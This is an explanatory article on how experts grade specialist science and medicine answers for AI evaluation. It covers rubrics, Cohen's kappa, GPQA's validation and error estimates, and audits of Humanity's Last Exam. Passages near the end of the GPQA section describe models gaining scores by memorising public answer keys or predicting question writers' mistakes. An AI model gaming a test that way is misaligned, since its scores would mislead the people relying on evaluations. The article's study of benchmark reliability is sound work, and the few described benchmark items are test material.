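# Expert scarcity and the grading of specialized science and medicine answers

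## What it takes to grade a specialist's answer

Grading an answer means deciding whether it is right, or how good it is. One teacher can grade a whole class's work in school arithmetic. In specialized parts of science and medicine, the grader, whether a person or a model, may need years of training in the exact field of the question. People with that training are few, their time is expensive, and they often disagree. Journals, examination boards and hospitals have long faced this problem. It now affects artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because language models, which write text in reply to requests, answer large numbers of specialist questions, and someone has to judge which answers are good.

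*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions for testing AI models, includes one about a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone is a sesamoid, meaning that it lies inside a tendon, in this case the sheet of tendon that attaches the muscle that lowers the tail. The question is how many paired tendons the bone supports, and the answer is a single number. If a model replies with a number and a fluent anatomical explanation, an anatomist who has dissected hummingbird tails could grade it. A veterinarian, or an ornithologist who studies birdsong, would probably have to search for the answer, and on some science questions capable outsiders fail even with full web access. Grading therefore depends on the specialty match, which is how close the grader's own field is to the question.

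*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, attributes the gap to what each reader looks at. A novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right, whether it separates established protocols from contested ones, and whether it is more confident than the evidence allows. Forum AI has a stake in this conclusion because it builds its evaluations around experts, but the hummingbird question supports it, because nothing in the style of the paragraph helps a reader judge the number.

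### Three ways of marking

Once a specialist has written down the correct number as the reference answer, or key, a non-specialist can grade responses by comparing them with it. All the expert time goes into the key, before any model answers the question. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to supply a rationale, a detailed solution and an answer short enough for a program to check. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), uses the same method for its short questions. One of these describes two experiments on the RNA of a single gene, and its key is four words long. A model grader, which is a language model that marks answers in place of a person, only has to recognize the same answer in other words.

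An answer key makes each further answer almost free to grade, but any mistake in the key will repeatedly fail correct answers and pass answers that share the mistake. Careful test-makers therefore pay a second specialist, an expert validator, to check the work. Wang and colleagues had at least one independent expert review every short question.

Many specialist questions have no short answer. A chemist may want to know how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule, changes its behavior, and two good replies could look quite different. For such questions an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Wang and colleagues' rubric for the phthalocyanine question gives a full point to an answer that explains why the traditional synthesis, which forms all the nitrogen bridges at once, leaves chemists little control over those positions.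 An answer that mentions the limits of the old method without that detail earns half a point. Each of their rubrics totals ten points, and seven count as success. In general form, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write it, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is the mark on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion.

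A rubric takes more expert time to produce than an answer key. Wang and colleagues designed the research questions to take a doctoral-level researcher at least three to five hours, and each question went through at least two independent reviews, followed by a further check of the whole set. Applying a rubric also takes expertise. Deciding whether an answer "correctly explains" a weak absorption band, for example, requires knowledge of chemistry, and the grader has to make that judgment for every answer. Wang and colleagues use a model as the grader and concede that the result is less objective than a comparison of two numbers and depends on how capable the model is. A sound answer that takes a route the rubric's writer didn't foresee can also lose points that a specialist reading it freely would have given.

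In direct expert judgement, specialists grade answers without a key or a list of criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method for work products such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. Experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, some by people and some by models. Most of the expert time goes into reading, which has to be done again for every new model. One comparison took over an hour on average. With three samples from each model, three graders for each sample and 220 tasks, a single model needed 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year for one person.

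The more open the question, the more of the work must be done after the answer arrives, when it is hardest to divide among people. Whether anyone can do that work depends on how many people have the right specialty, what their time costs, and how often they agree. For example, a field might have 500 answers to grade and only twelve qualified people in the world. If three of them must read each answer, at half an hour per reading, the job takes 750 hours, or more than 62 hours from each of the twelve. If they disagree often, each answer needs more readers, which raises the cost and takes more time from the same twelve people.

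### Agreement, chance and adjudication

The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same mark. Patwardhan and colleagues reported 71% agreement between their experts. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who marked answers pass or fail by tossing coins would agree on about half of them.

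Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is how much agreement beyond chance the graders reached. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders agree less often than chance. For pass-or-fail marks, the chance agreement is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates.

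Take two invented batches of 100 answers, each marked by specialists A and B.

| | Half the answers pass | Nearly all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 45 | 89 |
| Both fail it | 45 | 1 |
| Only A passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only B passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

When two specialists agree on 90% of answers and each passes half, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. When each passes 94 answers out of 100, the same 90% agreement is hardly better than chance, because two graders passing answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, of them. Of the 11 answers that at least one specialist failed, both failed only one. If the point of grading is to catch bad answers, these two graders have not shown that they can do it together.

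In real data, kappa can be low even when two graders usually agree, if most cases get the same grade. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe a case in which two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, 52 of them passes, but kappa was only 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then rearranged the figures so that joint passes and joint fails were nearly equal. With the number of agreements still at 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

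Competent graders can get a low kappa on a lopsided batch, since it may hold too few bad answers to test them. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the lopsidedness can also come from a grader who leans toward one verdict. Kappa therefore needs to be reported with the pass rates, and Kowalska and colleagues advise caution in comparing kappas from studies where those rates differ. They also call the usual cut-offs for "fair" or "good" agreement somewhat arbitrary. Neither measure shows whether the verdicts are correct, since two specialists who learned the same mistake from the same textbook will agree with each other.

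When graders disagree and a test needs one verdict, the usual remedy is adjudication, in which the graders discuss the case or another expert decides. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026), two specialists in gum disease separately classified 105 patients and agreed fully on 93. They settled five of the other twelve cases by discussion, and a third specialist decided the remaining seven. Kızıltoprak and colleagues decline to call the result a "gold standard". In the process used by Goldfarb and colleagues, a senior expert rules on ordinary disputes. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority if it cannot reach consensus. Goldfarb and colleagues also treat repeated disagreement as a sign that a criterion is badly worded, and they rewrite it. This is sensible because some disputes are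 about the rubric rather than the science.

Adjudication always produces a verdict, even when the evidence doesn't favor one. A four-to-three vote appears in the answer key the same way as a seven-to-none vote. Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule for *FrontierScience*, discarding any question on which the writer and reviewer could not agree. The resulting test is cleaner, but it omits the disputed parts of the field, where a reader might most want to know how a model performs.

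### When answers become ungradable

A class of answers is ungradable when no affordable panel of available experts can reliably tell better answers from worse ones. Whether a class meets this definition is a matter of degree. A larger budget makes a larger panel affordable. Availability varies, and a field of twelve people may have three who are free this month. The reliability required depends on the use, so a firm line needs a test with numerical thresholds.

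The expertise needed to grade an answer also depends on how fine a distinction the graders have to draw. A panel of cardiologists may easily tell a dangerous treatment plan from a sound one but be unable to rank two sound ones. That panel could then grade weak systems well but would struggle to grade strong ones.

Answers can be gradable even without written criteria. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a scale from crisp, where success is checkable and experts agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear. It treats how hard a task is to supervise as a separate question. Almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a bus, for example, though few people could define the criteria. The tasks that are hard to supervise are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically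 wrong.

A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates tasks that are merely expensive to verify from the other kinds and expects AI to take them over much sooner. The distinction seems right for grading, because money can buy more of specialists' time without making their judgement reliable. Years of training do not guarantee reliable judgement either. Goldfarb and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, hold that expert intuition is valid where a field has regularities to learn and practitioners get feedback over long practice. In a field without those conditions, answers could be nearly impossible to grade even if there were plenty of credentialed specialists.

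Some questions also span several specialties, so nobody is qualified to grade the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this by collecting experts' judgments that particular options are wrong. A cardiologist, for example, might be able to rule out the cardiac diagnosis on a list without knowing which of the others is correct. The paper's method uses these judgments to estimate a system's accuracy and to improve the system. This allows such answers to be partly graded, though each expert provides a weaker signal.

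### Why AI depends on marks

Developers use grades to train a model and then to check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. Grades for training can also come from rubrics, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses the score on a checklist of criteria as the reward that training tries to raise. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states a general rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

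Training on bad marks slows a model's progress and can also teach it errors that later grading misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, warn that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Suppose the graders in some branch of medicine all accept an outdated dose. A model that recommends it earns full marks in training, and again in the final test if the developer hires similar specialists to grade it. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their work on AI safety research. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

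Using models as graders does not easily solve the shortage of specialists. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that two models can both grade an answer as good when a specialist would reject it. The direct way to discover this is to compare the models' grades with specialists' grades.

Errors that graders miss can still be found later. Bowkis and colleagues observe that physicists have often corrected their mistakes because hypotheses in physics are easy to test, and that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In medicine, the way a patient's condition develops may reveal a wrong diagnosis, but someone may have acted on it by then.

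## GPQA: science questions that non-experts cannot answer with the web

An answer key is more trustworthy when a second specialist, working alone, arrives at the same answer. David Rein and seven colleagues recorded how often that happened for GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that they released in 2023. "Google-proof" means that a capable person from another field should fail to find the answer even with free use of the web.

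In one sample question on the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, two chemists are leaving an organic synthesis laboratory. One asks how it went, and the other replies, "Not well - my compounds are on top of each other." The options are that the compounds have similar polarities, similar boiling points or similar optical rotations, or that they are bonding to each other. The correct answer is similar polarities. Chemists often separate a mixture by chromatography, in which compounds travel different distances depending on their polarity, so two compounds of similar polarity end up in the same place. Anyone who has spent time in such a laboratory would probably recognize the complaint. An outsider would struggle to search for the answer because the question does not mention chromatography.

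### Writing and filtering the questions

Each question went through the same steps:

1. A specialist wrote a question with four options, chose the correct one and explained why it was correct.
2. An expert validator from the same field answered the question and commented on it.
3. The author had one chance to revise the question.
4. Another expert validator answered the revised version.
5. Three non-expert validators, who were capable people from other fields, tried it with unrestricted web access.

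*What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, an introduction to the benchmark, lists three versions of the question set. The extended set has all 546 questions the team collected, the main set has 448, and the Diamond set has 198. Most published model scores are for Diamond.

A question qualified for Diamond if both expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The team made an exception for questions that one expert answered correctly and the other missed through a clear mistake. Short descriptions of Diamond usually leave out this exception, though it may account for a large part of the set. The benchmark directory LabIndex lists expert validators' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, which would be 100% without the exception. If that average covers both validators, about 74 of the 198 questions had a wrong answer from one of them.

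### What the validators scored

Across the full set, the expert validators chose the keyed answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. The non-experts scored low despite considerable effort. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, describe them as highly skilled and report that they spent an average of over 30 minutes on each question. Rein gives an average of over 35 minutes and attributes this to the non-experts' own interest and the large bonuses for correct answers.

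Guessing raises both scores, so the gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34), and 65% corresponds to knowing about 53%. Half an hour on the web helped capable non-experts very little, so they could grade answers to these questions only by trusting the answer key. GPQA is deliberately difficult because it was made for experiments on how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do.

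Rein calculated the experts' 65% accuracy on the unfiltered questions, but people often quote it for Diamond, as the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis does in its leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A better comparison comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

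That score is low for questions that had already passed two expert validators. Part of the reason may be how closely the experts' specialties matched the questions. Rein notes that experts in the same subfield can know different things. The Diamond filter selected questions whose validators happened to know the specific topic, and a new panel would not have had that advantage.

### Rein's estimate of the flawed questions

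An expert validator may miss a question because the validator made a mistake or because the question is flawed. The experts' answers matched the key 65% of the time, so Rein started from the pessimistic reading that up to 35% of the questions could be wrong, ambiguous or without a correct option. The team then read all the expert validators' responses and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the validator had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases, about 9% of the total, as agreement raises expert agreement to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions suspect, or about 142 of the 546.

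The true number could be lower. Some validators presumably made mistakes they never noticed or admitted, especially since Rein's rough breakdown allows only 15 minutes for each expert validation.

The share of flawed questions could also be higher than 26%, despite the "up to", because a validator can match a bad answer key by luck, which makes the question look sound. Suppose validators had a one-in-four chance of picking the keyed option on a flawed question and admitted every mistake they made on sound ones. Only three-quarters of the flawed questions would then produce a mismatch, so about 35% of all questions would have to be flawed to produce the 26% that Rein found.

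Some flaws do little harm. Rein describes a physics question, much discussed online, that wrongly assigns Kraus operators to a quantum state instead of to a process that changes the state. Rein also reports a wrong coefficient in one of the formulas. A physicist told Rein that the keyed option was still recognizable as correct from general conditions that any valid answer has to meet. One of the expert validators pointed out the bad wording, but the question's writer could revise it only once, before that validator saw it, so the error stayed in.

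### How many flawed questions got into Diamond

Rein thinks that few flawed questions reached Diamond, but calls this an unmeasured intuition. We can make a rough estimate if we assume that 142 of the 546 questions are flawed in a way that prevents an expert from deriving the keyed answer. We also assume that on these questions each of the two expert validators independently has a one-in-four chance of choosing the keyed answer, and that the non-experts are guessing too.

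Under these assumptions, both experts match the key on one flawed question in sixteen, or about nine in all. There is an 84% chance that at most one of three guessing non-experts is right, which leaves seven or eight flawed questions in Diamond, a little under 4% of the set.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a one-in-four chance, because an expert who shares the question writer's misconception will choose the writer's wrong answer more often than a guesser would.

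| Chance that an expert matches a flawed key | Flawed questions that both experts match | Number left after the non-expert filter | Share of Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 9 | 7 or 8 | 4% |
| 1 in 3 | 16 | 13 | 7% |
| 1 in 2 | 36 | 30 | 15% |

These figures leave out the exception for admitted mistakes. If each expert had a one-in-four chance of matching the key, exactly one of the two would match it on about 53 of the flawed questions. If one in ten of the experts who didn't match it deferred to the question's author and conceded a mistake they had not made, four or five more flawed questions would get into Diamond.

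Later checks of the set support the lower part of this range. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had 20 new experts, 17 of them with PhDs, recheck Diamond. The team marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already doubted the answer. Seven is almost exactly the number expected from luck alone, but the estimate relies on so many assumptions that the match may be a coincidence.

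The new experts reviewed a worked solution based on the author's explanation, which may have swayed them and led them to miss some flaws. In a medical part of the same project, clinicians answered questions while looking at a model's answer. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149 questions. Recchia and colleagues then warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set, and the same clinician's agreement fell to 58% on the remaining 170. The other clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, showed no such change.

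Researchers have also looked for wrong answer keys by checking where models disagree with them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that relates each model's general ability to its answers on particular questions. The method flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an option other than the key. The paper interprets this as a sign of well-made wrong options, which GPQA includes to mislead non-experts, but a wrong key would produce the same pattern. The paper's main analysis treats GPQA's keys as correct because non-experts cannot reliably settle such disputes.

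*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three Diamond questions. The check found independent support for the key being wrong in one question, ambiguity in another, and the same wrong option listed twice in the third. According to the paper, agreement among models against a key is a reason to review it but does not prove an error, since models may share the same gaps.

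LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of Diamond, or 16 questions, may be invalid. Overall, the evidence suggests that roughly 3% to 10% are invalid. Later audits of *Humanity's Last Exam*, including *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, reported higher rates for some subjects.

### What the checking cost

GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and contributors earned nearly $100 an hour on average. Rein estimates that each question took about two hours of paid time: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validators and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts. At $100 an hour, 546 questions would cost about $109,000, close to the actual total. The actual total averages about $220 per question collected, or $606 per question in Diamond.

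By this breakdown, the makers spent an hour per question checking that outsiders could not answer it and half an hour having specialists check the answer key. A third expert validator would have cost about $25 more per question, or $14,000 for the whole set. If experts match flawed keys only by luck, requiring all three to match would have cut the number of flawed questions that pass expert review from about nine to about two. It would also have removed many sound questions, because experts often get those wrong too.

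Rein points out that specialists could easily spend much longer on each question, which could push the cost of a similar set toward a million dollars or more. Recruitment may be a harder problem than cost, because the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and are not looking for extra income. A project like GPQA therefore has to rely on their interest in testing AI, and a higher hourly rate may do little to attract the best checkers.

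### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In September 2024, o1 reached 77.3% on Diamond and became the first model to beat the experts OpenAI had recruited, though its scores ranged from 93% in physics to 65% in chemistry. By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the best ones.

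Rein suggests treating the expert agreement rate as an agreement ceiling, the score above which differences between systems no longer show quality because experts disagree on the remaining questions. For the unfiltered set, the ceiling is 74%. A model that rises from 60% to 70% on that set has probably improved at science. A rise from 80% to 90% is harder to interpret, since many of the extra points must come from questions whose answer keys may be wrong.

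Diamond's ceiling is higher because of the filter. If the only flawed questions are the seven that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable, the ceiling is 96.5% (191 of 198). If 8% of the questions are flawed, as Epoch AI estimates, it is 92%. GPT-6 Astra's score is just below 96.5% and well above 92%.

If seven answer keys are wrong, a model that knew the science perfectly would score 96.5%, and a model scoring 100% would have reproduced all seven errors. Rein expects gains above the ceiling to come increasingly from models learning to predict question writers' mistakes. Some are predictable, such as common misconceptions and obvious typing errors. The questions have also been public for years, so a model could have learned some of the keys in training.

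Small differences between top scores mean little. One question is worth half a percentage point, and the three leading models on Vals AI's final list are less than one point apart. Artificial Analysis reports 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Vals AI reports 94.4%, so the score varies about as much between testers as it does between the leading models.

GPT-6 Astra's score means that its answers differ from the answer key on about seven questions. To find out whether a future model is better, specialists would first have to decide which answers to those seven are correct, and these may well be the questions on which specialists disagree with each other. The answer key has saved specialists time on nearly all the other questions.

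Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new reasoning tests will have to give up at least one of four features of the old format: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. One of Epoch AI's own projects gives up the last of these by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Grading stays easy even though no human knows the answer, but the method requires such a program, and one seldom exists for a chemist's research plan or a physician's advice.

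### When specialists miss most of the questions

Another specialist can reproduce most GPQA answer keys. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, is much harder for people in the field. SecureBio, the pandemic-prevention organization that developed the test, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions. After peer review, editing and the removal of questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their self-declared areas of expertise.

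OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models and also found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Newer models have widened the lead. Experts score 21.1% on the text-only part of a July 2026 version of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on that part and the company's own Beam scored 52%.

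These percentages are not comparable with GPQA's because the scoring is stricter. Each question presents four to ten statements, and Reflection AI gives credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a person has a 78% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, they get a six-statement question right only 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). By the same arithmetic, a score of 56% corresponds to about 91% on each statement. If the virologists answered under this rule, they probably knew far more than a score of 22% suggests, but the models were still well ahead.

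Experts also score low on other SecureBio tests. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a score of 33% beats the median expert on questions matched to that expert's field. On World-Class Biology, which requires written answers, a score of 14% beats the average PhD-level biologist.

At that level, expert validation cannot mean what it meant for GPQA. If two reviewers each independently matched the key 22% of the time, both would match it on only about 5% of the questions, or roughly 25 out of 500. SecureBio kept 322, so its keys must rest on something other than two specialists separately reaching the same answer. SecureBio says that each scenario represents "a few virologists' consensus" on how to solve the problem. Such a consensus can be well founded, since people often recognize a good solution they would not have found themselves, but it is a weaker check than an independent answer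 because reviewers who read a persuasive explanation may accept its mistakes.

SecureBio was surprised that individual experts were so poor at identifying the consensus, and suggests that models do better because their training draws on knowledge scattered across the whole field. This is plausible and fits Rein's remark about experts who know different things. But if so, a high score shows only that a model agrees with what a few specialists settled on, including any mistakes they share.

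SecureBio also saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". The models may be wrong in those cases, or they may have found an error the reviewers missed. Another virologist's answer would not settle much if virologists match the key only about one time in five. An experiment could settle some of these disputes, but it would take far longer than the 15 minutes Rein's breakdown allows for an expert validation.

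## Humanity's Last Exam: reference answers that other experts rejected

GPQA covered three sciences, so its makers could find a second specialist to answer every question. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers more than a hundred subjects, from metal fatigue to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and its reviewers did not have to work out the answers themselves. Several groups have since rechecked parts of the exam, and most of their estimates of the share of questions with a faulty or disputed reference answer fall between 15% and 30%.

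### How the organizers gathered the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, organized the exam. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, and most of these contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which the two organizations published with the HLE Contributors Consortium in 2026. Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 public questions, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. About three-quarters of the questions ask for a short exact answer, and the rest offer five or more options. Contributors could draw on unpublished research if experts in the field would accept the answer as unambiguous.

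The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The organizers first tested every question on several leading AI models. They kept a question only if the models failed it or, for a multiple-choice question, did worse on average than random guessing. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000, which went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor make it precise and closed-ended, and about 6,000 candidates remained. The organizers and expert reviewers then chose the public set and a private set, which they hold back to detect models that have memorized the public questions.

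*Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is seldom enough to derive an answer that the best models could not find, and Rein's breakdown for GPQA allowed three times as long for each expert validation. Reviewers could still reject a vague question, but the correctness of the reference answer depended largely on the person who wrote it.

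After the release, the organizers ran a public bug bounty for reports of faulty questions. It closed on March 21, 2025, and they finalized the set at 2,500 questions on April 3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. The errors described below therefore passed both rounds of review, and most also remained after the bounty.

### How filtering on model failure concentrates wrong keys

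Suppose a contributor writes a chemistry question whose true answer is 4 but enters 6 as the key. A model that correctly answers 4 doesn't match the key, so the question counts as one that the model cannot solve. A question with a correct key gets through this filter only if it is hard, but a wrong key lets a question through almost regardless of difficulty. Easy questions with wrong keys may be the surest to pass, because every model will answer them correctly and be marked wrong.

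The organizers' counts show how strong this effect could be. There were 70,000 attempts, and 13,000 questions reached reviewers. If 3% of the attempts (2,100) had wrong keys and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached reviewers. The filter alone would have raised the error rate more than fivefold.

The effect also grows as models improve, because better models solve more of the sound questions, which then drop out, while the questions with wrong reference answers remain. The last column of the table shows the result if the models had failed only half as many sound questions.

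| Wrong keys among all attempts | Wrong keys among the 13,000 that passed | If half as many sound questions had passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 16% | 28% |
| 5% | 27% | 42% |

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The 70,000 attempts may include several versions of the same question, a model will sometimes make the same mistake as a contributor and match a wrong key, and the reviewers presumably caught some of the errors. But the arithmetic shows that the finished exam can have a high error rate even if its contributors are careful specialists who get 97 out of 100 keys right.

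The incentives probably led to more wrong reference answers. When several models disagree with a contributor, either the question is hard or the contributor is wrong, and the prizes and co-authorship rewarded contributors who decided the question was hard. The organizers also encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by adding options, if a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such changes are a sensible way to remove lucky guesses, but each one can also introduce an error that causes models to fail the question.

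GPQA's non-expert filter has the same weakness, since a non-expert is unlikely to match a wrong reference answer. But GPQA also required expert validators to reach the reference answer themselves, which removed most of the wrong ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* did not apply an equivalent check to every question.

### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists compared the answers and rationales with published research. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a stated margin of 3.7 percentage points. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers and that about a fifth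 were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question.

The stated margin looks too narrow. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of about 5 points for a rate of 29% among 321 questions, or a range of 24% to 34%.

FutureHouse's examples show several kinds of objection. One question is about how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed glass container of medicine, can be used after a pharmacist opens it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, and the rationale cites a United States Pharmacopeia standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the same standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that a pharmacist should use an ampule immediately. They also found a slide in a public presentation that could have misled the contributor. Anyone who knows how to read the standard can settle this dispute, but doing so would probably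 take more than five minutes.

Another question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key says oganesson, of which researchers have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objects that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Those are good reasons to reject the question. But a chemist could defend the answer because oganesson is in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. Further measurements would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the question means.

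FutureHouse's case is weakest on a question about what adult snakeflies eat. The reference answer is nectar, and its rationale mentions several papers that recorded this. FutureHouse could not find those papers, and a study it consulted found aphids and some pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of related insects. This casts doubt on the reference answer but doesn't refute it, because a single observation in an obscure journal would make it correct.

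The 29% therefore includes both answers that are plainly wrong and answers that only conflict with some published evidence. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of 149 questions, less than half of those it examined.

### The organizers' reply

The organizers responded in a September 2025 revision of their paper. They had run their own peer review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, following FutureHouse's proposal, and experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

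They attribute much of the gap between 18% and 29% to the rule for counting a question as disputed. Their own rate on the subset rises from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. The 25% falls inside the wider margin calculated above, so the two groups' measurements may hardly conflict.

Which rule is better depends on the kind of mistake one expects. The stricter rule discards a lone reviewer's objection, which helps when that reviewer has misread the question or lacks the exact specialty. In fields as narrow as those in the exam, though, there is a real risk that the lone objector is the only reviewer who knows the topic. In the organizers' review, the stricter rule removed 7 of every 25 questions that had drawn a dissent from the list. If FutureHouse's objections held up at the same rate, its 29% would fall to about 21%.

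The organizers also argue that such disagreement is normal for difficult, expert-graded tests, especially on health topics. Even if that's true, the affected questions aren't useful for measuring models. If experts reject 18% of the reference answers in the subset, a model that always agreed with the experts would score about 82%.

Wrong reference answers mattered little when the exam came out, because o1 scored only 8% and had many sound questions left to solve. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% without tools and 57.9% with them, according to ddxgz in *Frontier Model Benchmarks Need Maintenance, Audits, and Rolling Updates*. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, those questions account for more than a third of its misses with tools.

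### HLE-Verified

The most ambitious recheck, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions and tries to repair them. It judges each item's question, final answer and rationale separately, which matters because an item can have a correct answer with a bad rationale, or a correct derivation for a badly worded question.

In the first stage, outside specialists marked each part of an item as valid or invalid. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted an item without changes only if they found the question and answer sound and saw no serious ambiguity. They confirmed 668 items, or 27% of the exam.

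In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to items that seemed repairable, and each correction had to preserve what the question was meant to test. Models could generate further repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This process repaired 1,143 items, and the remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

Many of the repairs change only the rationale, which is not used in scoring, and others fix notation, so these figures do not show that 73% of the exam was wrong. About half of the items that failed the first stage still had fully valid answers.

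Some of the errors are clear. One question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye, and asks where the damage is. The original reference answer, the reticular formation (a diffuse network in the brainstem), was corrected to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. In biology and medicine, 97% of the defects in answers were simple errors like this one, and very few were vague, incomplete or badly formatted answers.

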